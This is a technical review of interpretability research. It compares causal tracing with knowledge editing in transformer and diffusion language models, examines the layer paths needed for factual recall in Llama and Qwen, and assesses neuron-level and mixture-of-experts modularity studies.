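Benz and colleagues argue that if an edit had really updated the model's record of Musk's birthplace, the new answer would emerge at about the same depth as the old one. Their argument is suggestive, but the logit lens misses information it can't decode. "South Africa" could be present long before layer 39, and ROME might write "Germany" in a form the lens can decode more easily.

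### Tracing and editing in diffusion models

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) systematically compares layers in masked diffusion models. Such a model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides, rather than writing from left to right. The paper mainly studies LLaDA 8B, which its developers trained from scratch, and Dream 7B, which started from the weights of Qwen 2.5 7B.

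One study of LLaDA and Dream traced facts that each model answers correctly. Separately, it edited CounterFact facts with an adapted version of MEMIT, moving a window of four edited layers up the model one layer at a time. The rank correlation between the two methods' rankings of the layers, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely, was 0.98 for LLaDA and 0.33 for Dream. In Dream, tracing effects decline after the early-to-middle layers, but edits keep working over a much broader range of layers.

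Errors in the tracing are unlikely to explain Dream's low value. Park and Jo also located facts with gradients and by setting MLP outputs to zero, and in Dream both rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the one from tracing. All three methods therefore give similar rankings, which match the editing results poorly.

The 0.98 correlation in LLaDA is compatible with the near-zero correlations in GPT-J because they measure different things. Park and Jo used different facts for tracing and for editing, so they could only compare layer averages. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* compared individual facts at the same layer. Suppose that at layer 5, two facts have tracing effects of 0.6 and 0.8 and edit scores of 0.95 and 0.93, while at layer 25 their effects are 0.1 and 0.2 and their scores are 0.50 and 0.48. Layer 5 has the higher average on both measures, but at each layer the fact with the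 larger tracing effect has a slightly lower edit score. Tracing could therefore find a good layer for a model without finding the best one for a given fact.

Tracing can also fail to identify the best token to edit. In DiffuGPT-m, a diffusion model with 355 million parameters, tracing effects were strongest at the subject's first token, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the subject's last token.

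### One layer for all facts

Editing at one layer can work for nearly all facts, so it may not matter much if tracing can't identify the best layer for each one. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited every fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, using five datasets and R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. They compared the best layer for each fact with the layer that did best on average, which they call the golden layer.

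On CounterFact, GPT-2 XL scored 1.000 when each fact was edited at its own best layer and 0.987 with the golden layer. The difference wasn't statistically significant in six of the 15 combinations of model and dataset in the results table. It was largest on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where GPT-2 XL fell from 0.890 to 0.826 and Gemma from 0.930 to 0.854. Choosing the best of many layers for each fact also gives that method some advantage by chance, so the real benefit of separate layers may be even smaller.

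The golden layers varied in depth between models but changed little between datasets. One would expect this if editing success depends mostly on how well a change at a layer spreads through the rest of the model, and less on where each fact is stored.

To find such a layer without trying them all, Datta and colleagues use gradients, which show how much a small change in each weight would change the prediction error. For each layer $L$, they take the gradient for the old answer and the gradient for the new one, multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and sum the results over a sample of facts:

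$$\text{score}(L) = \sum_i g_L(\text{old}_i) \cdot g_L(\text{new}_i)$$

They then edit the layer with the highest score. A layer scores high if both answers are sensitive to the same weights in it, and if changing those weights shifts both errors in the same direction. The score measures how responsive a layer is, so a layer can score high without containing the old answer.

For GPT-2 XL and R-ROME on WikiBio, this method scored 0.748, compared with 0.689 for the layer chosen by tracing. That closes a little under half of the gap to the golden layer. The difference was smaller on CounterFact (0.959 against 0.942). SaLEM, an older method that also relies on gradients, scored only 0.406 on WikiBio, so gradients aren't always better than tracing. Tracing beat picking layers at random. This fits the results from LLaDA, since tracing can give some information about which layers of a model are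 good to edit on average.

### Rules in three forms

Tracing may be more useful if different kinds of knowledge peak in different layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked at 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each expressed as a formula, a description in words and a worked example. An edit might change the formula for the geometric mean from $\sqrt{ab}$ to $\sqrt{a+b}$. The model should then also describe the mean as the square root of the sum, and give 5 for the numbers 16 and 9.

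They traced each form separately in four models. The effects peaked in these layers:

| Model | Formulas and descriptions | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 2–4 | 13–15 |
| Qwen2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B | 3–5 | 12–14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7–9 | 15–16 |

The test is systematic, and the order is the same in all four models. But the 1,000 samples for each form come from repeating the 200 rules, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent samples would.

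Wang and colleagues infer that the forms are stored in different layers. But an instance also requires the model to combine the rule with numbers. If the model does this in later layers, it may still be using information from the rule's name in those layers to process the prompt's other tokens. The tracing peak would then move to a later layer even if all three forms used the same stored rule.

They then built an editor that changes formulas and descriptions together in the early layers and instances in the middle ones. Compared with the strongest alternative, it improved use of the new rule on numerical instances by 13.9 percentage points on average, and consistency across the three forms by 50.2 points. The new method also combined the edits, while the alternatives edited each form independently, so the improvement could come from the combination and not from the choice of layers. Swapping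 the two groups of layers while keeping everything else the same would separate these causes.

### Three explanations for the mismatch

An edit may override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose the MLPs in layers 10 to 14 each add 1 to the logit of "Seattle", and an edit in layer 20 adds 8 to the logit of "Paris". The model answers "Paris", even though the MLPs still add a total of 5 to "Seattle". An edit below layer 10 could have the same effect if its output stays in the residual stream.

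This explanation predicts that edits work at many layers, above and below the original store, which fits the high scores throughout GPT-J. It also predicts that the old answer returns when a prompt doesn't trigger the edit, as with the dentist who is still recommended for tooth pain. And it allows the new answer to emerge at an unusual depth, which fits the early appearance of "Germany". *Does Localization Inform Editing?* sums up the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The researchers found this surprising because later layers should depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. It is perhaps less surprising in the middle of the stack, where swapping neighbouring layers does fairly little damage.

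A second possible explanation is that facts are spread over so many layers that almost any edit reaches part of them. If so, tracing should predict edit success better for facts whose tracing effects are concentrated in a few layers, and for edits that cover several layers at once. In the GPT-J study, tracing raised the explained variance only from 92.7% to 92.9% for the 74 facts with the most concentrated effects, and editing five layers didn't improve the match either. Spread-out storage is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Facts could still be spread out, though, because a concentrated tracing effect may only show that the information passes through a few layers.

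Causal tracing may measure where information flows while the model processes a particular prompt, rather than where it is stored. If so, its peak should move with the prompt's wording even though the weights stay the same, as it did for the Eiffel Tower. Tracing should also agree with other methods that measure the effect of internal vectors, as it did in Dream, and be most useful for repairing noisy inputs, as it was for fact forcing. But flow and storage are related, since Meng and colleagues' test with frozen MLPs suggests that the middle MLPs supply information as well as pass it on.

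All three explanations could be true of the same model, and recall may also need several steps in different layers. The first and third probably explain most of the mismatch, because both account for why editing works across a wide range of layers without assuming that each fact is stored in all of them.

### From a successful edit to a place of storage

A successful edit at a layer shows that a vector written there can steer the output, but the layer may have held nothing about the subject before the edit. Datta and colleagues edited randomly chosen layers on zsRE, a set of factual questions, and got average rewrite scores of 0.85 for GPT-2 XL and 0.96 for Llama 2 7B. If a successful edit proved that the layer already stored the fact, most layers of Llama 2 7B would have to store most of these facts.

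A failed edit also doesn't show that the fact is missing from the layer. Park and Jo's first method succeeded for 92% of one-token answers in LLaDA, but for only 27% of four-token answers. The method computed the new value with all four tokens blank, so the edit often failed once the model had filled in some of them. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the computation, success rose to 73% with edits to the same layers, so the original choice of layers had been good enough. A longer optimisation accounted for some of the gain, but on its own it raised success only to 39%.

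A mismatch between the traced layer and the best layer to edit is equally weak evidence against storage at the traced layer. The traced layer might store the fact in weights that also store many other facts, so that editing it does more damage. There might also be a second copy of the fact elsewhere, or the fact might be easier to override at another layer.

Erasing a fact has the same weakness as a test as writing a new one. An edit that subtracts 5 from the logit of "Spain" makes that answer unlikely whether or not the edit deletes the weights that supported it. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to remove the suspected weights without optimising for any answer, then check whether the fact disappears under every wording while similar facts survive. As a control, removing the same number of weights from other layers should leave the fact intact.

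## The layers needed to recall a fact in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) look for the layers that must process a name before the model can recall a fact about it. They conclude that models store each fact across several layers and can usually retrieve it by more than one route. Erasing a fact at its source would require knowing which weights hold it, and those are harder to find than the layers needed for recall.

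Hochman and colleagues use the example "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which should continue with "German". In the usual account of recall, the layers add Merkel's properties to the residual stream at her name, and attention later moves the right one to the end of the prompt. To study the first step, they change the residual stream only at the tokens of "Angela Merkel" and let all layers run at the other tokens.

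### Locking the subject's state

They start by finding the layer after which the stream at "Angela Merkel" needs no more processing. To test a layer $\ell$, they take the stream as it leaves that layer and give the same vectors to every higher layer at those tokens:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_{\ell+1} \quad \text{for all } j > \ell+1$$

The paper calls this locking. Higher layers can no longer change the state at the name, but the final token, "is", can still read that state through attention at every layer. Locking the stream too early makes the model continue with something generic, such as "The". The end layer is the lowest layer at which the locked model still answers "German", which is layer 9 in the paper's illustration.

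Hochman and colleagues ran this test on 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each model, all with one-token answers that the model gets right. The end layer averaged 4.61 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and 7.97 in Qwen3 8B, which has 36, though it reached 15 or 20 for some facts. Kwon and colleagues' causal tracing peaked at almost the same layers, layer 4 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen before instruction tuning.

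Hochman and colleagues describe the answer as "fully available" at this point, but locking cannot show that. Although the name needs no further processing, the layers above still run at "is" and could use a clear representation of Merkel to look up her language there. Hochman and colleagues also cite evidence that later tokens can retrieve facts too when the relation follows the subject, as in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is".

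### Searching for a minimal path

The next step is to find out which layers below the end layer the name can skip. This requires a second prompt with a different answer, here "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". The two names have to be of the same kind, have the same number of tokens and stand in the same position. The search then goes as follows:

1. It feeds the embedding of "Angela Merkel" straight into a higher layer, such as layer 5. The layers in between receive the stream of "Bill Gates" at those tokens, so anything that "is" reads from them concerns the wrong person. The model answers "English", so this jump is too long.
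2. It finds the highest layer that the embedding can jump to without changing the answer from "German". This is layer 4, which becomes the first layer on the path.
3. It takes the output of layer 4 and again looks for the longest jump that works, which leads to layer 8.
4. It continues until locking the newest output is enough for the right answer, or until it reaches the end layer.

If $w_j(h)$ is again layer $j$'s write for the input $h$, the path through layers 4 and 8 computes

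$$x_1 = h_0 + w_4(h_0), \qquad x_2 = x_1 + w_8(x_1)$$

The stream that leaves layer 8 here contains two writes, compared with nine in a normal run. For each jump to pass, the model must answer "German" both when the layers above the path run normally and when the stream is locked from the end layer upwards.

A path is minimal if removing any of its layers would lose the answer. It isn't necessarily the shortest path, since a fact could have one minimal path with three layers and another with seven. The search is greedy, meaning it always takes the longest jump available and never reconsiders it. It shows, for example, that jumping over layer 4 loses the answer when the layers after the jump run normally, but not that layer 4 is still needed once the search has skipped some of those later layers too. It usually is, but removing one more layer from Amber-7B sometimes repaired part of the damage,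 so a few layers on these paths may be dispensable.

### Few gaps in Llama, more in Qwen

To look for an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues repeat the search without the end layer as an upper limit, so that it can continue to the top of the model. They found an alternative that differed from the primary path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The averages are:

| | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
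|---|---|---|---|---|
| End layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The numbers for Llama's primary paths are consistent. Layers are counted from 0, so a path that ends at layer 4.61 spans 5.61 layers. Subtracting the 0.7 skipped layers and adding 1 for the embedding gives 5.91. The primary path uses about 88% of the layers up to its end in Llama and 78% in Qwen.

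The primary path skips at least one layer for 78.6% of facts in Qwen but only 33.1% in Llama. Hochman and colleagues describe the paths as often sparse and full of gaps, and list this among the findings that hold for most facts, but it holds for most facts only in Qwen. For the other two thirds of Llama's facts, the primary path consists of every layer from the bottom to the end layer, so the search shows only that the name must pass through the first few layers in order.

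Some of these early layers probably matter for any text, since Nepal and colleagues found the first two necessary for coherent writing. Running the search on a prompt that requires no stored fact, such as one asking for the first letter of "Angela Merkel", would show how much of a typical path is processing that any text needs.

The number of layers needed may also depend on the kind of fact. In some cases, the models needed fewer layers to name a continent than to name a company's headquarters. But the ranking of relations by path length differed between the two models, and between primary and alternative paths, so path length is not a reliable measure of how specific a fact is.

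### How the search shapes the alternatives

The alternative paths end 9 to 10 layers later than the primary ones, but the search method is biased toward late endings. It always makes the longest jump it can, and without the upper limit it can jump past the original end layer. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the primary path is always the most compact route, but a search that tried all combinations might find a shorter alternative that also ends early.

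The alternative's depth also depends on what the skipped layers receive. In a variant of the search, Hochman and colleagues gave them the most recent state on the path instead of the stream of "Bill Gates". The mean path lengths hardly changed, but the alternatives ended later, on average at layer 17.73 in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen. Use of layers 27 to 30 in Llama rose from 1–3% of paths to 9–15%. The researchers suspect that information about the wrong person forces the model to establish the right answer earlier. The primary paths still ended in the same place, but the search did not allow them to end any later.

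For a given way of searching, the lengths seem to be stable when the noise changes. The paper infers from this that the amount of computation is "an intrinsic property of the task", but that is a broader claim, and the same facts take Llama 5.91 steps on one path and 9.47 on the other.

Two paths can also share most of their layers and still count as different. For example, a path through layers 0, 1 and 4 and another through layers 0, 1, 4 and 12 would count as two, even if layer 4 stored the fact in both cases. On average across all facts, the alternative paths rely on a deeper set of layers, but that doesn't show whether the two paths for any one fact share a layer. A layer that appeared on every path for a fact would be a good candidate for where the fact is stored.

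Hochman and colleagues tested whether parts of different paths can work together by joining the beginning of a primary path to the end of the alternative one. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of the prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. The later layers can evidently use a state that different earlier layers produced, so the two paths are probably not entirely separate mechanisms, at least for about a third of the facts.

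### When the final state isn't enough

If a path simply loaded "German" into the stream at "Angela Merkel", the state at the end of the path should contain everything that the rest of the model needs. Hochman and colleagues tested this in four ways. In the table, the final state is what the path's last layer puts out, and the percentages show how often the model failed to give the right answer:

| Test | What the layers receive at the name | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
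|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation knockout | The path's own states, then the wrong person's state above it | 99.50 | 94.95 | 99.40 | 94.35 |
| Downstream injection | The wrong person's states below, the final state above | 44.50 | 76.60 | 56.05 | 76.85 |
| Path and continuation | The final state on the path and above, the wrong person's in skipped layers | 34.45 | 48.25 | 53.20 | 64.55 |
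| Global broadcast | The final state in every layer | 37.00 | 61.95 | 62.65 | 78.65 |

The knockout almost always destroys the answer, so the later tokens still depend on the subject's state above the end of the path. Downstream injection keeps that state correct but replaces everything below it, which loses the answer for 44.5% of Llama's primary paths. The final token can attend to the name at every layer, so these failures may occur because it lacks information about Merkel from the lower layers, or because information about Gates from those layers interferes.

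Global broadcast removes Gates altogether and still fails for 37% of Llama's primary paths, so the wrong person's states can't be the only cause of failure. Putting a processed state into the lowest layers may also cause failures, because these layers normally receive something close to raw embeddings. Path and continuation differs from global broadcast only in the skipped layers, where it uses the state of Gates. Its failure rate is about 3 percentage points lower for Llama's primary paths and 9 points lower for Qwen's. This suggests that using the wrong person's state in the skipped layers does less harm than using the right person's state in the wrong form.

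Hochman and colleagues also test each path one layer at a time. They give the layer the wrong person's state but restore its correct output at the name. If the model still answers "German", later tokens don't need to read Merkel's state at that layer, and the layer matters only for what it passes to higher layers. Later tokens do need to read the right state in at least one layer for 50.1% of Llama's primary paths, 63.8% of Qwen's, and more than 80% of the alternative paths in both models. Paths with such a layer are longer, averaging 7.4 steps against 4.4 for Llama's primary paths. Recall thus often draws on several successive states of the name, so a single finished state can't replace them all.

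In about 15% of all paths, the right information must reach later tokens as early as layer 0. This surprised Hochman and colleagues, because the stream there contains only the name's embeddings and no retrieved facts. The model may be copying the name to a later token and retrieving part of the answer there. If so, some of the knowledge is in layers that the search never tests, because it restricts processing only at the subject's tokens.

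### From needed layers to stored facts

Hochman and colleagues infer from the length of the paths that the knowledge is spread across the weights of several layers. But they also say that a layer can be on a path because it extracts part of the answer from its weights, prepares the stream for a layer that does, or makes the extracted information usable, and only the first of these involves storing the fact.

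In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, for example, the search would put both layers on the path, although the first only copies a word and a neuron in the second stores the fact. The model also has to assemble a name like "Angela Merkel" from several tokens, so the path would probably span several layers even if one MLP stored her language.

Because the search skips whole layers, it can't show whether a layer is needed for its attention step or for its MLP. Choe and colleagues found that early attention plays a different role in Qwen than in Llama. This might explain why Qwen's paths have more gaps, but testing it would require a search that can skip attention and MLP steps separately.

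One result is evidence against name assembly as the main explanation. Hochman and colleagues took the state of the name's last token from each layer on a path, inserted it into a separate prompt for describing a subject, and checked whether the model wrote out the full name. It did so for at least one layer on only 12.9% of Llama's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. Recall apparently doesn't require a state from which this method can recover the name. The result doesn't rule out assembly, though, because the model might still represent the person in a form that the method can't detect.

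A layer can also be necessary without contributing anything specific to Merkel. When the search skips a layer, the stream on the path loses that layer's entire write, including anything the layer would have added for every person. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found such a case in Qwen3-0.6B, using ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the lead of the right answer by 27%. Giving the same neurons their values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because these values hardly varied. The model needed the neurons, but there was no evidence that they held anything about a particular capital. The preprint is small, but its control would suit the path search well. Instead of deleting a skipped layer's write, one could replace it with the layer's average write for other people:

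$$x' = x + \bar w_j$$

If the model still answered "German", layer $j$ would be contributing nothing specific to Merkel, but the present method could include it on the path anyway.

There is better evidence that several layers contribute to an answer. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models recall drug groups, found that restoring the output of a single MLP had minimal effect in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Restoring a window of ten MLPs consistently helped if the window covered the early layers. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes factual recall as a sum of several independent mechanisms that all push towards the right answer. If no single contribution is enough on its own, removing one can change the answer even though the others don't depend on it.

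Such a sum can also produce many minimal sets without duplicate copies of the fact. Suppose eight layers each add 1 to the logit of "German", and a rival answer starts 3.5 ahead. Any four of the layers are enough and no three are, so there are 70 minimal sets, some pairs of which have no layer in common. The fact is both distributed and redundant in this example, but the model stores only one set of eight contributions.

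Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, make a similar argument about connections between components. They searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that can identify the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each solved the task perfectly but shared only 96 connections. They attribute this to the number of possible sets, which grows so fast with model size that there is unlikely to be only one that works. An alternative path is therefore weak evidence for a second stored copy.

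Different layers also don't necessarily carry out different computations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for copying a token that appeared earlier in a sequence. The circuits varied with how common the tokens were in the training data, and even between repeated runs. But connections found for one group of tokens also worked for the others, and the parts that most circuits shared achieved at least 99% of a full circuit's performance in all but the smallest model. Hochman and colleagues suggest that backup paths work by a "distinct processing logic" because the relations that need the longest paths are different there. To establish that, they would have to compare what the layers compute as well as which layers are on the path.

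Two of their conclusions are well supported. For most facts, the name has to pass through more than one layer before the model can use it to give the right answer, and more than one set of layers is enough when researchers control what the name passes through. Neither result shows how many layers hold the fact in their weights. The researchers also suggest that editing works by changing a necessary step of recall, which could explain why the traced layer is often not the best one to edit, but they made no edits to test this.

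### Do models use the alternative path?

It is unknown whether a model uses the alternative path when nobody interferes with it. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the deeper layers may not enrich the name in a normal run, and that these layers' ability to do so could be a useless remnant of training.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates the possibilities with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit it at the same moment, either is enough to break it, so removing one makes no difference. If Suzy's rock hits first, Billy's does nothing, although it would have broken the bottle without hers. Similarly, a second path for a fact could retrieve "German" in every run alongside the primary path, or only when the primary path fails, as in self-repair. Mueller notes that researchers had found the second pattern in language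 models but had not yet demonstrated the first. More often, each cause adds a measurable amount to the effect.

The test by Hochman and colleagues only records whether the model answers correctly, so it can't distinguish these cases. They could do so by keeping the primary path intact, removing what the extra layers of the alternative path write at the name, and measuring the logit of "German". If the logit fell, those layers would be contributing in normal runs, and if it stayed the same, they would be either idle or fully redundant.

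The size of the answer's lead may also determine how many alternatives there are. In another experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Replacing the values of 12 neurons with those from the question about the first step often changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. Where all 12 together could change the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could often each do so. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had a small lead, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test. Hochman and colleagues look for sets that preserve the right answer, so in their experiment a large lead should make alternatives more common.

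Models that process images offer some evidence on whether later layers can take over. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on factual questions about pictured objects. One of them, LLaVA-MORE-8B, is built on Llama 3.1 8B. It answered 23% of the questions correctly, while the original language model answered 41% correctly when given the object's name as text. The test included only pictures that LLaVA-MORE had identified correctly. In this model and two similar ones, the identity of the pictured object becomes readable only in the middle to late layers, after the early MLPs that normally help to recall facts.

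Venhoff and colleagues then copied the early MLP outputs from the original language models into the three image models. On questions that only the language model had answered correctly, this recovered 35% of the lost answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions. If the deeper layers could recall the same facts equally well, late recognition should have done much less harm. But further training had changed the language model inside each image model, and the deeper layers may be less able to use the state produced by a picture than the one produced by a name. LLaVA-MORE still got 23% right, so later layers may recall some facts.

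## Testing for modules among neurons and experts

Skipping whole layers can't isolate a module whose parts are spread over many layers. Two studies from mid-2026 removed smaller units instead and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### The most important neurons for 46 tasks

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 70B. They sorted 46 tasks into four domains thought to rely on different networks in the human brain. Eight tasks test language skills, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Twenty test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine test physical reasoning, such as judging whether a rubber duck floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as judging how someone feels after winning a competition.

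Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different answers. "The keys on the table" continues with "are", for example, and "The key on the table" with "is". For every MLP neuron $i$, Han and colleagues compared its activation $z_i$ at the last token of the two prompts and calculated a score:

$$\text{score}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}) \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

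Here $L$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of the other answer. The score estimates how much $L$ would fall if the neuron's activation were replaced with its value from the other prompt. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to $L$, the score is 0.3. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores 0, however much the model's output depends on it.

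Each task was represented by its top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model. The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons they share divided by the number that appear in either set. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With sets of 2,000 neurons, two tasks would share about 457 neurons at the first rate and 117 at the second. Two random sets of that size in a model with 2 million neurons would share about two, so even tasks in different domains overlap far more than chance would produce.

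The top neurons for all four domains are mostly in the same middle to late layers, but each domain has largely different neurons there. Only the language neurons are also common in the early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that these early neurons parse the text for the reasoning in later layers.

### Disabling one task's neurons during another

The 46 tasks form 2,070 pairs of a source task and a different target task. For each pair, Han and colleagues ran the target task but gave the source task's top neurons the values they would have had on the other version of the target prompt. If the target prompt is "86 + 15 =", for instance, these neurons get their values from "86 + 16 =". Accuracy on the target task fell by the following number of percentage points:

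| Domain of the source task | Other tasks in that domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Averaged over all pairs, the drop is 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. The within-domain average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. It would be about 19 points if each domain counted equally. For social reasoning, the difference between the two columns isn't statistically significant.

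Language separates most clearly from the other domains. Language neurons hardly affect other tasks, and the neurons of other domains lower accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. This is a double dissociation, which Nepal and colleagues did not find for maths and factual recall when they skipped whole layers. However, five of the eight language tasks depend on telling singular from plural, so the "language" neurons may mainly track grammatical number, much like those Niu and colleagues found in BERT.

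### How well the result holds up

Giving neurons values from the other prompt actively points the model to the wrong answer. Han and colleagues also tried two neutral replacements in Qwen 2.5 32B, the neuron's average value and zero. These are the drops within each domain, in percentage points:

| Domain | Value from the other prompt | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
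| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With the neutral replacements, the drop in other domains was 0.6 or 0.7 points in every case. The pattern still holds, but most of the large drops came from inserting misleading information. When the top neurons merely stop contributing, the model usually still answers correctly, so other neurons must be able to supply enough for a correct answer.

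The separation also weakens as the sets get larger. In the same model, accuracy fell 12.9 times as much within the domain as outside it for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 2.6 times as much for the top 5% (43.0 points within the domain and 16.6 points elsewhere).

Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2 Small to check whether the tasks themselves create the pattern. This model does well on the language tasks but fails nearly all the others. Its top neurons separated language from the other domains but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This suggests that shared vocabulary alone doesn't produce the four domains, although such a small model may also represent the words less well.

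A second check compared the overlaps with how similar the prompts are in meaning. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. But the effect size was only 0.14 when similarity was measured with embeddings of whole sentences, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for three cruder measures. Much of the overlap may therefore reflect what the prompts are about.

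Question format could also contribute to the grouping, because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question. Three of the social tasks use a similar template. If those three shared more neurons with the physical tasks than the other social tasks did, format would explain part of the grouping.

Han and colleagues' method of selecting neurons probably also exaggerates the separation. A neuron that responds to any question, or helps produce any one-word answer, behaves almost identically for both prompts in a pair and so scores near zero. The method therefore misses much of the processing that all domains share.

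### Six families of experts in Command A+

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) studied Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model from Cohere. In each layer, a small network called a router sends every token to 8 of 128 experts, which are separate MLPs. One further expert processes all tokens. If the model had modules, the router might send Arabic text to one group of experts and mathematics to another.

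Salomone and colleagues recorded which experts the router chose for different kinds of text. They then assembled six families, each made up of the 16 experts that the router favoured most for one kind of text compared with text in general. They pre-registered the test, fixing the families and their expected roles before disabling any experts.

They disabled a family by preventing the router from choosing its experts in any layer. The router then picks the next-best experts, so eight still process each token. A family counted as a module if it met two conditions. Disabling it had to harm its own kind of text at least two standard deviations more than disabling random sets of 16 experts did. The harm to any other language (for a language family) or ability (for an ability family) also had to be at most a third of the harm to its own. A strict version of the rule also accounted for the uncertainty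 of each estimate.

The table gives the rise in prediction error, measured in nats per token. A rise of 1 nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.

| Family | Own text | Limit from random experts | Worst effect elsewhere | Simple rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass, by 0.002 | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
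| Maths | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) | Fail, by 0.009 | Fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | | Fail | Fail |

Disabling the Arabic family of experts raised perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. All the other families except general reasoning also had a real effect on their own text, but the effect wasn't selective enough for them to count as modules. Spanish had looked like a module on the first set of passages, but on an independent corpus of Wikipedia articles, disabling the Spanish experts also harmed performance on Arabic, although the two families share only 2 of their 16 experts.

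The maths family looked selective when Salomone and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to correct solutions, but less so when the model had to answer questions. Disabling the family then lowered accuracy by 0.16 on a maths test (four questions out of 25) and by 0.11 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (about nine out of 80). Disabling the code family made the model much worse at predicting code problems but didn't change how many of 60 programming tasks it solved.

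Arabic passed on both corpora and under the strict rule, and passed again when Salomone and colleagues repeated the test with the model's weights at full precision. It did not have to pass an accuracy test, because the model's scores on the language questions were too close to perfect to be informative. Arabic has its own script and vocabulary. Salomone and colleagues suggest that routing can separate such surface features more easily than kinds of reasoning, so the Arabic module may be a vocabulary module.

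They also disabled up to 32 of the experts that the router uses most widely across all kinds of text. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell gradually, by about 0.11 in total, which is no more than the drop from disabling the 16 maths experts. They interpret this as distributed, redundant computation. The experts that the router chooses instead can evidently do most of what the disabled ones did, though 80 test questions are too few to measure the loss precisely.

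The design may miss modules that span several layers, because each family appears to consist of 16 expert numbers, with the same numbers disabled in every layer. Training doesn't normally link expert 30 in one layer to expert 30 in another. If the maths experts were number 30 in layer 5 and number 77 in layer 20, a family defined by number would miss part of the module and include unrelated experts. Choosing experts separately in each layer would be a fairer test.

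To check their method, Salomone and colleagues analysed Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model in which other researchers had found separate experts for languages and tasks. They found the same separation. However, the result they report concerns which experts the router chooses, so it doesn't show that disabling experts would correctly identify a module.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Han and colleagues | Salomone and colleagues |
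|---|---|---|
| Unit | One MLP neuron | One expert |
| Amount disabled | 0.1% of neurons | 16 of 128 experts |
| Selection | Estimated effect on the answer | How often the router chooses the expert |
| Control | Equally large sets from other domains | Random sets of 16 experts |
| Standard for a module | More damage within the domain than outside it, on average | Worst damage elsewhere at most a third of the damage to its own text |

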